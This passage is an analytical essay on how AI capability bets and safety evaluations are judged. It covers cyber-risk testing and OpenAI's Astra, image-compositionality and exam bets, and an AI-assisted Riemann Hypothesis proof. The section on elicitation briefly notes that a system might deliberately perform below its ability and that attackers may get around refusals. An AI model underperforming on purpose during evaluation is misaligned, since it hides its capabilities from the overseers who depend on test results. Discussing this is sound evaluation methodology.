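3. A proxy task stands in for that crime, since nobody can test the model on a real hospital. The testers might build a practice network with the same kinds of weakness.
4. The evaluation setting fixes which tools, how much computing and how much expert help the model gets.
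5. The results are, say, no successful break-ins in 100 attempts.

An error at any step can invalidate the argument. The developer may have overlooked a risk model, such as an expert criminal using the AI to work faster. The practice network should be easier to break into than most hospitals' networks, so that a model that fails there would presumably fail against a real hospital too. If it is harder, failing there proves little. And after 100 failures in 100 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, which is not reassuring if criminals can make thousands of attempts.

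Elicitation is probably the hardest step. The testers have to try about as hard as a determined attacker would, possibly with tools that appear after the model's release. They also have to distinguish refusal from inability. When Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the disguised PlanBench problems, claiming that a response would be harmful, Kambhampati's group left its result blank instead of entering a zero. Counting a refusal as a failure would be a mistake for a developer too, since an attacker may find a way around it. A test also underestimates any system that deliberately performs below its ability.

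### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI declined to claim that one of its own models lacked an ability, writing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, which it hadn't yet released. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a model is "Critical" if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed earlier models one level lower, at "High".

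Before OpenAI knew whether Astra had the capability, it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model for risky actions during training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. In effect, the burden of proof fell on the claim that Astra lacked the capability.

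A capability can remain plausible after a failed test if earlier results had already made it likely. Suppose someone was 90% sure that a model had a capability, and the model then failed a test that would reveal it 95% of the time. The chance that the model had the capability would still be 31%. The same failure would reduce a starting estimate of 50% to about 5%.

Taken literally, "we cannot rule it out" is true of every model, since no finite number of tests can rule an ability out completely. The statement was informative only because OpenAI had put earlier models below the Critical level. It would be more informative if the company said in advance how likely a capability must be to count as not ruled out, and what results would bring it below that threshold. Otherwise a company could make the statement about any model it wanted to seem impressive, or omit it for a model it wanted to sell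 soon.

In this case the doubt lasted 25 days. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

### Whether the cost of error should decide

One argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that wrongly treating a model as safe does far more harm than wrongly treating it as dangerous. Suppose that unnecessary precautions do 1 unit of harm, and that releasing a dangerous model without precautions does 100 units, all of which they would have prevented. The precautions are worth taking whenever the chance that the model has the dangerous capability is above 1%. Suppose someone puts that chance at 50%, then sees the model fail a test that would reveal the capability, if present, 95% of the time. They should still put the chance at about 5%, so they should take the precautions. The test would have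 to reveal the capability 99% of the time for a failure to lower the chance to about 1%.

The stakes determine how much evidence somebody needs before acting, but they aren't evidence themselves. In this example, the chance of a dangerous capability is 5% whether the damage would be 100 units or 100,000. This fits the view of Aijaz and co-authors that an uneven standard makes sense when a discussion is meant to guide a decision. A company can reasonably treat a model as dangerous while thinking it probably isn't.

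The rule has two weaknesses. First, precautions can also do harm. OpenAI points out that a model that finds security flaws can help defenders fix them before attackers find them. Second, if someone imagines a large enough disaster, the required probability falls so low that no test could satisfy it. Agreeing beforehand on the tests, the effort put into elicitation and the acceptable remaining risk would prevent this. Somebody other than the developer should have a say in those terms, because the developer profits from the release while other people bear much of the damage.

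Another reason to put the burden of proof on developers, however large or small the possible disaster, is that only they can run an unreleased model as often as they like, train it further and remove its refusals. An outsider who had to prove that the model was dangerous would usually fail for lack of access, even if it was.

When a system is put to a beneficial use, the potential harm from errors can put the burden of proof on the claim that it has the ability. When Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems that had no solution, it recognized 27 of them as unsolvable and wrote a full but useless plan for 54. They argue that nobody should use such a system where safety depends on its plans. A hospital that wants to rely on a model's plans needs evidence that the model can plan, while a developer that wants to release it without special safeguards needs evidence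 that it can't plan an attack. The same middling test score may not be enough evidence for either of them.

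## Whether winning a bet settles the wider argument

In June 2025 Scott Alexander won $100 by betting that AI would learn to draw certain pictures. Gary Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but disagreed with him about what the win showed. A passed test can mislead just as a failed one can, so the winner still has to show that the test measured the ability in dispute.

### The raven, the llama and the red basketball

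The dispute began with DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that turned written descriptions into pictures. It was bad at "compositionality", meaning putting the parts of a picture together as described. If someone asked for an astronaut holding a fox with lipstick on, the program often put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox.

Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems within months. A commenter called Vitor thought this was naive. He believed the program failed because it had no internal model of the world, and that a true solution looked "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with full human intelligence.

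They made a bet in June 2022, on terms that Alexander gives in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025, they would give five descriptions to the best image model they could get access to, with Alexander choosing the model:

1. Stained glass: a woman in a library has a raven on her shoulder, and the raven has a key in its mouth.
2. Oil painting: in a factory, a man is looking at a cat wearing a top hat.
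3. Digital art: a child rides through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail.
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox that has lipstick on.
5. Pixel art: a farmer stands in a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands.

The model would draw ten images for each of five descriptions. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the descriptions, one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". The loser would pay $100, and the writer Gwern would judge any disagreement.

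| Date | Model | Descriptions drawn correctly | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3, then cut to 1 | Alexander, then outside raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Edwin Chen, who ran the outside rating |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

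Allowing ten attempts at each description made the test much easier. A model that draws a scene correctly in only one image out of five will probably succeed at least once in ten attempts. Its chance of doing so for at least three of the five descriptions, which is enough to win the bet, is about 99%.

GPT-4o exceeded the bet's terms by drawing all five scenes correctly on its first try. A model that draws each scene correctly one time in five would do that about once in 3,000 tests.

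### Who decides whether a basketball is red

Alexander first claimed victory in September 2022, three months into the three-year bet, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Imagen would not draw people, so he replaced the people in the descriptions with robots. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct. The robot in the cathedral didn't look much like a farmer, though it wore a little hat, and he judged it leniently because the original bet hadn't asked for a robot. Parti, another Google model, got two descriptions right and a third only in its eleventh image, one more than the bet allowed.

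After readers objected, Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of his raters to judge Imagen's pictures. Nine of them accepted the best cat. They split five to five on the llama, partly because the bell looked like a globe. Nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. Surge AI concluded that only the cat clearly passed.

Surge AI also had people guess the descriptions from the pictures alone. Nobody mentioned a farmer or a cathedral, or put the bell on the llama's tail. This is a good way to judge a picture, because someone who has read the description knows to look for a farmer and may see one in a robot with a hat.

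Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait the full three years. Other people then forecast whether a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a 90% probability from 85 forecasters, and Alexander reports a 62% probability from prediction markets. When Chen gave DALL-E 3 only two out of five, some traders were furious with him.

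One miss doesn't show that a 90% forecast was unreasonable, since one in ten such forecasts should fail. But these forecasters had to predict the judge as well as the models. Suppose someone thought a model had a 95% chance of satisfying a lenient judge and a 30% chance of satisfying a strict one, and couldn't tell which kind Chen would be. Their forecast would have been about 62%, however much they knew about image models.

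By June 2025, the judge's strictness hardly mattered. Gwern was willing to call GPT-4o's basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, and a stricter judge might have refused. But Alexander needed only three correct scenes and had four without the basketball, whereas in 2022 he had needed the judge to accept both the llama and the farmer.

### What Marcus said the bet didn't show

Alexander's 2025 post opens by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality". The bet's terms did not include mastery, and in 2022 he had expressly avoided claiming that Imagen had achieved it. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, called this a "motte and bailey", in which someone proves a modest claim and then declares victory on a much larger one. Here the modest claim was that AI could now draw some particular scenes, and the larger one was that it could correctly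 combine whatever parts people described.

Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw a new scene with five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel.

Marcus is right that success on five descriptions doesn't prove success on all of them. But Alexander also reported in his post that GPT-4o couldn't quite draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. So the two men disagreed about what the results meant, even though they agreed on roughly what the model could do.

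Marcus's description also has about ten separate requirements, while most of Alexander's descriptions in the bet have about five. If a model gets each requirement right 90% of the time, independently, it will draw a scene with five requirements correctly 59% of the time and one with ten requirements 35% of the time. It will fail the scene with ten requirements four times in a row about 18% of the time. So four failures could come from a model that is fairly good at combining parts but makes occasional mistakes.

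How much Alexander's win should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the other side thought it was. Suppose someone thought Alexander's view and Vitor's were equally likely to be right. Alexander's view made a pass by June 2025 90% likely, and Vitor's made it perhaps 20% likely. After the pass, that person should give Alexander's view about an 82% chance of being right. Marcus says he stayed out of the bet because he thought developers could fix any known set of examples without solving the general problem. If his view made a pass 70% likely, the same result would raise Alexander's chance from 50% to only 56%, so the bet would be much weaker evidence against Marcus than against Vitor.

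### Whether the models had seen the test

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, are in a system's training data. It can happen by accident when a developer collects text and pictures from the web. Marcus also suspects that companies deliberately pay large numbers of subcontractors to produce examples like those critics have published. Alexander's five descriptions had been public for three years, so a company could have commissioned many pictures to match them, such as pictures of llamas with bells on their tails. Marcus doesn't show that OpenAI did this. His evidence is that the model did worse on descriptions that nobody had discussed before.

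To check for contamination, a tester should write new items that are as hard as the old ones. If a model gets 95% of the public items right but only 60% of the new ones, the public score is misleading. Marcus's comparison can't show contamination because his new descriptions were also harder. He mentions one that was about as hard as those in the bet, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and GPT-4o drew it correctly. One picture is little evidence, but it counts against the idea that the model had only memorized the five scenes.

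Ernest Davis, who often writes with Marcus, has tested image models more systematically. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2025) gave ChatGPT 17 requests that he or Marcus had first tried in 2022, such as a rabbit with four ears. The model had three chances at each, and Davis told it what was wrong after each incorrect picture. It failed four of the requests in July 2025, down from 11 in November 2024, and its wrong pictures were mostly much closer to what he had requested.

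These requests had been public for about two years when ChatGPT failed 11 of them, so publication alone hadn't taught it the answers. The later improvement could still have come partly from training on pictures of this kind. Davis added one new request in 2025, a bicycle with both pedals visible and correctly aligned, and ChatGPT failed it. One request is too few to show whether it failed because the request was new or because it was hard.

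Whether one of the four remaining failures counts as a failure depends on what Davis wanted. He asked for a coffee cup with many holes and rejected the result because the coffee would run out. Someone who only wanted a picture of a cup with many holes might have been satisfied.

### Whether every barrier falls to the same methods

Alexander thinks the bet fits a pattern in which people say that AI can never do some task without "real understanding", and then AI does it with better pattern-matching. As Astral Codex Ten described the cycle in 2022, a company shows a new model doing amazing things, and a critic (usually Marcus) finds simple tasks that it fails and concludes that those tasks need true intelligence. Alexander expects the next model to do them. He believes that matching deep enough patterns is what people call understanding, so humans and AIs differ greatly in degree but not in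 kind.

The pattern is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims that AI faces a barrier on the basis of one model's mistakes. But it is weak evidence of how often such barriers are overcome, because people choose which cases to remember, as they do with the retold stories about "never".

It also isn't clear what counts as the same method. DALL-E 2 was a separate image program, whereas GPT-4o is a language model that also produces pictures. Alexander can say he predicted in 2022 that a better language model would help, while Marcus can say the developers had to change the design. In an April 2022 tweet, preserved on a fan wiki's page *Gary Marcus*, Marcus wrote that "Compositionality *is* the wall" after seeing ten pictures that all failed to show a red cube and a blue cube as described. Neither man said beforehand how different a system would have to be to count as a new approach, so the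 improvement doesn't settle whether the old approach was enough.

Alexander guesses that the remaining failures occur because the model is like a person who hears a long description once and tries to keep it all in mind while drawing. He admits that he can't prove this and that the comparison isn't obvious, since the model can still access the description. If he is right, a model should do much better once it can draw part of the picture, check the description and then continue. But it would also need to detect its own mistakes, and Marcus found that GPT-4o misread the pictures it had just drawn.

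### "Easy to find" at the end of 2027

Marcus ended his reply by offering Alexander another bet. In less than an hour, Marcus had found half a dozen failures that a teenager would notice. He predicted that such examples would "still be easy to find at the end of 2027" because of limitations inherent in language models.

The prediction has a date, but "easy to find" is a very low bar. Somebody who tries one description a minute on a model that gets 90% of them right should expect six failures in an hour, which is what Marcus found. A critic who knows where models are weak will find failures faster. And a model that makes a million pictures a day and fails one time in a thousand will still produce a thousand failures a day that people can post online.

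Marcus's own examples show the problem because their results are mixed. In 2022 he made "horse rides astronaut" famous as a picture that image models couldn't draw, since they kept putting the astronaut on the horse. *Image generation* reports that he tried it on Google's Imagen 4 in June 2025 and got no correct pictures in four attempts. Imagen 4 also couldn't draw a watch showing 3:20, apparently because watches in advertisements usually show 10:10. OpenAI's o3 did better on some of the old examples. A few months later, *What scaling does and doesn't buy you* praised the graphics of Google's new image editor, Nano Banana, but argued that parts and wholes were still a problem.

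In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison posted a picture by OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle (Willison, 2026). The astronaut has strange gripping toes, but all the figures are in the right place. This is a single picture that somebody else made and liked enough to share, so it shows that the model can draw the scene but not how often it does.

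The same model still has failures that Marcus could cite. Keleher asks every new image generator for a spider without its left front leg, and reports in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want* that this model was the first to remove a leg, but it removed the wrong one. Labels have been another weak point. Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025) discusses pictures in which GPT-5 put names on the wrong parts.

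If the question is only whether some failures exist, Marcus will almost certainly be right at the end of 2027. To find out whether image models have mastered compositionality, the two sides would need to agree on a failure rate and on a rule for choosing the descriptions. For example, a program could pick three characters at random from a list of 50, and give each of them one of 20 changes to its body and one of 20 objects to hold. That makes 8 trillion possible descriptions (counting order), too many for anyone to prepare for individually. Marcus could then predict that the best public model will get more than 40 out of 200 wrong on the first try. A model with a true failure rate of 10% would almost never do that badly, so the prediction could easily turn out to be wrong.

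Marcus also says that failures will be much harder to find once AI really matches people. Human illustrators should therefore get the same 200 descriptions for comparison, because they too will sometimes forget which character has the extra leg.

Even a high failure rate wouldn't show that the cause was inherent in language models. Someone would still need to compare them with a different kind of system, or at least show that the rate had stopped falling as the models improved.

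### The professor who graded his own bet

In January 2023 Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a midterm exam from his course on labour economics. It scored 31 out of 100, which was a D. Caplan concluded that AI was overrated, and said that at least 95% of new technologies promise far too much. Matthew Barnett, who had bet against rapid AI progress in 2022, this time bet on it. Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, gives the terms:

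- By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. It may take each exam only once.
- Caplan will grade the answers as he would a student's. If the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of the six, Caplan owes Barnett $500, and otherwise Barnett owes Caplan $500.
- Barnett paid his $500 at the start.
- If Barnett thinks an exam or its grading was unfair, he can appeal to Alex Tabarrok or another economist they agree on, who can replace that exam with an earlier one.

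GPT-4 came out two months later, and a reader used it to take the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100. An A started at 60, and only three of his students had done better. He had expected a C that year and a B in three years.

In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett had run the same exam, tried to copy Caplan's strict grading, and given GPT-4 a 66. The grades for individual questions differed much more than the totals. On a question about inflation and the minimum wage, GPT-4 got 17 out of 20 from Caplan and 8 from Barnett, though for different answers. On a question about selfish students, it answered "false" in Caplan's run and "true" in Barnett's. With one attempt per exam, such luck could decide a close case.

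Caplan first suspected contamination, because he had published the exam and his suggested answers on his blog. Friends assured him that GPT-4's training data didn't include them, but he also tried an exam from a new course with no earlier exams. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he gave the model's answers 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class, and compared himself to doubting Thomas. GPT-4's high score on new questions made memorization an unlikely explanation for the first result.

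He didn't concede the bet after the first A. He thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and noted that inflation was reducing the value of what he would owe. Under the terms he doesn't have to pay before 2029, so the bet had no official result when he changed his mind. He wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him.

That was a larger change of mind than the exam results justified. GPT-4 got full marks on two questions about what the economists Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had written, but 3 out of 10 on one that needed ordinary supply-and-demand reasoning. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports that it scored only 4 out of 90 on questions from recent final exams in a second-year course at the University of Rochester. Readers of Caplan's first post had also asked whether passing exams had much to do with being useful at work. If Barnett wins, he will have shown only that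 AI can pass Caplan's exams, which is some evidence about its ability in economics generally but not much about its ability to do jobs.

### Moving the goalposts

When doubters change what counts as success after AI has met the original standard, people accuse them of moving the goalposts. The complaint is older than today's language models. In *Artificial Intelligence and Real Understanding*, Chopra (2014) wrote that there is always some further ability that supposedly marks "really real" AI. His example was Marcus, whose standard at the time was reading a newspaper as well as a human can.

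Some tests are bad, and nobody should have to defend one forever because they once agreed to it. Readers can distinguish replacing a bad test from moving the goalposts by checking whether the person named the new test before seeing its result and still accepts the old test's result.

Caplan passes this test. He doubted the first exam only after GPT-4 had done well on it, which looks suspicious, but he then chose a new exam without knowing how GPT-4 would do. If it had failed, he would have had good reason to suspect contamination. When it got the top score, he accepted the result. His Bettor's Oath, reprinted in Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), similarly requires a bettor to state any reservations when making the bet, "not after I lose it".

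Alexander failed this test in September 2022, when he decided that a robot could count as a farmer after he had seen the robot. He later corrected this by returning to the original deadline. Optimists can also change the criteria, usually by making them easier to meet.

Marcus accepted that Alexander had won, and he didn't invent his objection to escape the result. He had argued in June 2022, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, that the question was whether the general kind of failure persisted, not whether a model still failed on particular strings of words. But he hadn't said how often a model must succeed to meet that standard, and he chose his example of five characters on a stage when GPT-4o was already available for him to try. A failure found by searching for one shows that the weakness exists, but it can't show how common the weakness is.

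Someone can also follow the rule every time and still be wrong repeatedly. Suppose a doubter names a test in 2026, admits losing in 2027, names a harder one, and loses that in 2028. Each new test is fair. But if the doubter says each time that this test is the one that requires real understanding, others have good reason to trust the next such claim less.

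## Bets on what AI would not achieve in mathematics

Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, so someone who bets that AI can't prove a theorem can lose beyond reasonable dispute, whereas two people who bet on whether AI can write a Pulitzer-caliber book may never agree on who won. Bettors have still argued over bets about mathematics, mainly about how much a person helped and what counts as a proof.

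### An Olympiad gold by 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest that gives school students new problems every year and about an hour and a half to solve each one. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the dangers of advanced AI, bet on whether an AI would win gold there by 2025. Yudkowsky thought it more likely than Christiano did.

Models reached that level in July 2025. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who later lost a bet of his own, told Epoch AI, a research institute, that "every frontier model basically has gotten a gold". That favours Yudkowsky's estimate over Christiano's, but a bet on "gold" also needs to specify the time limit and what help is allowed, because a model that takes a week over each problem or gets hints from its developers hasn't done what the students do.

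An Olympiad gold medal was also weak evidence of research ability. Litt thought that the open problems AI had solved by then were about as hard as the easier or mid-level Olympiad problems. He warned against judging a problem's difficulty after a model has solved it, because people are then tempted to say it wasn't hard.

### Papers as good as the year's best

In March 2025 Litt made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu about AI's ability to do mathematical research. Besiroglu had bet against rapid AI progress in 2022 and conceded, and this time he bet that AI would succeed. Litt describes the terms in a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*. Besiroglu gave his own version of the terms in a play-money market, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025).

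| Term | Litt's version | Besiroglu's version |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Mathematics | Number theory |
| Standard | Comparable to the best few papers of 2025 | As good as papers in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2025 |
| Cost | Comparable to human experts | $100,000 of computing per paper |
| Human help | AI works "autonomously" | No detailed guidance on the mathematics |
| Deadline | By 2030 | March 2030 |
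| Judge | Litt | Litt |

Litt gave 3:1 odds, so he had to be more than 75% sure that AI would fail, and Besiroglu more than 25% sure that it would succeed.

The two versions could produce different winners. The *Annals*, one of the most prestigious journals in mathematics, publishes around 40 papers a year, according to a commenter on the market. An AI whose papers matched the weaker half of those would satisfy Besiroglu's wording but not "the best few". If an AI did superb work in combinatorics but poor work in number theory, it would satisfy only Litt's wording.

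Litt seems to have seen the problem. In the market's comments he called the bet an imperfect proxy for what he and Besiroglu were discussing, and said the $100,000 was a rough guess at what a top mathematician's *Annals* paper costs. He didn't know how he would rule if models wrote great papers in only some parts of number theory. He planned to lean towards Besiroglu if the result was unclear, which helps because Litt is judging his own bet.

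He also said that AI had to be able to produce such papers repeatedly, but allowed one exception. If an AI "autonomously proves the Riemann hypothesis or something", he wrote, traders should expect the market to resolve in Besiroglu's favour.

**Litt changed his mind** in February 2026, writing that he now expected to lose his bet. He was prompted by First Proof, a test described in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Eleven mathematicians took ten lemmas, intermediate steps towards larger theorems, from their own unreleased papers and gave everyone a week to prove them. OpenAI's model seemed to get five right and Google DeepMind's six, though experts disagreed about one of the six. Together the two models solved about eight, at least partly. In the mathematicians' own trials, the best publicly available models had solved two.

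Litt said this was better than he had expected. He had told Epoch AI that the models were "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory, and that their biggest obstacle was being unable to do any task that takes a person six months. In February he concluded that he had been badly calibrated even about the models that already existed. He still thought the best mathematicians were more original. But he doubted that research has any "mystical aspect" that models can never reach, and he asked whether he himself could have invented the most famous concepts in his field.

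The bet runs until 2030, and his expectation isn't a concession. Besiroglu's market stood at 63% in an archived copy from April 2026. One trader wanted to bet against AI but held back because he feared a company would claim success while hiding a lot of human guidance. He complained that six months after the 2025 Olympiad, nobody outside the companies knew exactly how their models had won gold.

### A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by the end of 2026

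For a number *s* greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Mathematicians extend it in a standard way to other numbers, including complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the negative even integers, the function is zero only at numbers whose real part is 1/2.

The conjecture matters because those zeros control how far the primes stray from their expected pattern. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion and is wrong by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). If Riemann was right, the error there cannot exceed about 1.1 million, and a similar limit applies to numbers far too large to check. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the hypothesis one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000,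 offering $1 million for each.

On 21 December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet Litt that there would be a proof by the end of 2026. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the odds were even and Schwartz won $200. Mowshowitz mentions no condition about who had to find the proof.

Each man had to be more than 50% sure of winning, but Litt was probably almost certain. In March 2025 he joked about people who expected AI to prove the hypothesis in 2026 but didn't expect Apple to give Siri a language model before 2027. Mowshowitz says that Litt could easily have hedged. Suppose a market had been selling $3 coupons that paid $100 each if a proof appeared in time. Litt could have bought four for $12. Without a proof, he would have won $200 from Schwartz and lost the $12, for a profit of $188. With a proof, he would have collected $400 from the coupons and paid Schwartz $200, which is also a profit of $188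 after subtracting the $12.

On 20 November 2026, with 41 days left, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. He said the method also proves a broader statement, the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis.

The argument is adapted from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used multiplicity, roughly how many times over a function is zero at the same point, which mathematicians find by differentiating the function. Whole numbers can't be differentiated in the same way, so Alpöge needed a substitute. He and Claude tried a chain of transformations called theta lifts, which together would serve the same purpose as multiplicity. Claude suggested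 a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, or a million lifts for a trillion numbers. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

### How anyone can check 17 million lines

"Checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to. Eight days before the announcement, the mathematics blog Xena published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which sets out four questions to ask, especially about code that an AI wrote. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the proof passed on all four:

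1. **Is the statement right?** Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formula at the top of the file, but not that the formula is the famous problem. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because it forgets to exclude zero (0³ + 0³ = 0³). For Riemann, the checkers used the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people reported that it did. This isn't a formality with programs of this size. When Xena's author tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a much bigger one.
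3. **Does the code prove that statement?** The checkers put Mathlib's version in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with a mathematical proof, resting on ordinary set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

Lean has had bugs that could let a false proof through, so the variety of checkers matters. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one program is unlikely to be in all the others. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

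Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit Claude's answer. Xena had also published the questions before anyone outside knew of the proof. Few bettors fix both their test and their rules for judging so far in advance.

Other AI results have had weaker checks. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone settling a bet by asking whether "the paper comes with a Lean proof" could easily pay the wrong person.

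One critic of the Riemann proof claimed on the day of the announcement to have found a serious flaw, and said three days later that the code doesn't prove Riemann's statement at all. The journalist Jesse Singal reports that Gary Marcus helped spread her claims, and that experts think the checks have held up. The two comparison tools had tested exactly what she disputed in her later claim, so to be convincing she would have to show where they went wrong.

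### How much Claude did

Claude worked with Alpöge. The Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* describes him as a prizewinning number theorist who said after graduating from Harvard that he dreamed of solving the Riemann Hypothesis. He says that he chose the setting and combined two ideas from a simpler problem, one of them new, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He dates the main steps from 6 October to 16 November.

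The only evidence for all of this is the account of an Anthropic employee, who released the proof the day after the company's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical explanation was false. The checks show the proof is correct whatever his motives, but they can't show who thought of what. He hasn't published his prompts or said how much computing power he used.

The mathematician also can't fully explain Claude's contribution. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which he says that he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He took the summary from a machine-written account.

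The facts refute anyone who said AI would never contribute to a proof this important. They don't show that Claude could have done it with a less able partner, or with none. The mathematics writer Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember this as the moment when AI overtook humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. Establishing that would require giving the same model a comparable problem to solve without human help.

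This also matters for Litt's other bet. He made an exception for an AI that proved Riemann "autonomously", but Claude had Alpöge's help. The proof probably also exceeded the $100,000 that Besiroglu's terms allow for a paper. The Israeli newspaper Globes, citing the BBC, reports estimates that AI companies spend tens of millions of dollars on computing for problems like these. The proof doesn't win Besiroglu the bet now, but it makes him much more likely to win by 2030.

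### What forecasters had expected

In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one around 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many of them rarely update their numbers, so the site's forecast probably lagged behind their real opinions. About five weeks before the announcement, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said that the problem needed "something beyond current AI" and suggested "maybe 2050". According to Understanding AI, superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

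Some of these forecasts were more wrong than others. A median of 2035 leaves some probability for earlier years. If a forecaster gave each year the same chance of bringing a proof, assuming none had come before, a median nine years away means about 7% a year, and a little under 1% for the last six weeks of 2026. The superforecasters' 10% looks better, although it covered several problems. The proof is only mild evidence against them, since it favours a forecaster who had said 50% over them by five to one.

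Tao's remark is harder to score because it includes a "maybe" and "current AI" is vague. Alpöge used a version of Claude that Anthropic hadn't released, so Tao could say this wasn't what he meant by "current AI". But he would then have to explain why he named a date 24 years away for something a company already had, or nearly had.

Anthropic made a narrower prediction after Claude failed to prove the hypothesis in August. Claude had raised the share of the relevant zeros known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, but the company wrote, in a passage quoted by Freedom Bunker, that it didn't expect the techniques Claude had used to lead to a full proof. The November proof may well use different techniques, in which case the prediction was correct. Even so, anyone who took it as a reason to expect no proof soon would have been badly misled. The failed attempt, which Anthropic reported,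 was also poor evidence of what a specialist could do with Claude three months later.

Somebody also asked Claude for a forecast covering 40 days. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Spreading the Metaculus median evenly, as above, gives about 0.8%. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's biggest mistake was not asking why anyone would want to know. People seldom ask about such a short period without a reason, and the proof may already have existed. Hanson gives the same reason for refusing a stranger's bet that looks impossible to lose.

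Schwartz deserves credit, but it is hard to say how much. If he thought a proof more than 50% likely while others thought it 1% likely, the result favours his view by more than fifty to one. But people hear about him because he won. If a hundred people each make an independent bet with a 1% chance of winning, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will win. Mowshowitz also found a story from July 2026 in which the Riemann Hypothesis falls on 21 November 2026, the day of the certification. In the same story, Gödel's theorem falls the following February, so its author probably didn't have a reliable method.

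After the proof, the real-money price of a bet that the P versus NP question, another Millennium problem, would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz calls that an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.

### The same proof under different wordings

Suppose people had made each of these predictions about the Riemann Hypothesis with a deadline at the end of 2026. On the facts of early December, they come out differently:

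| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| There is a proof | True |
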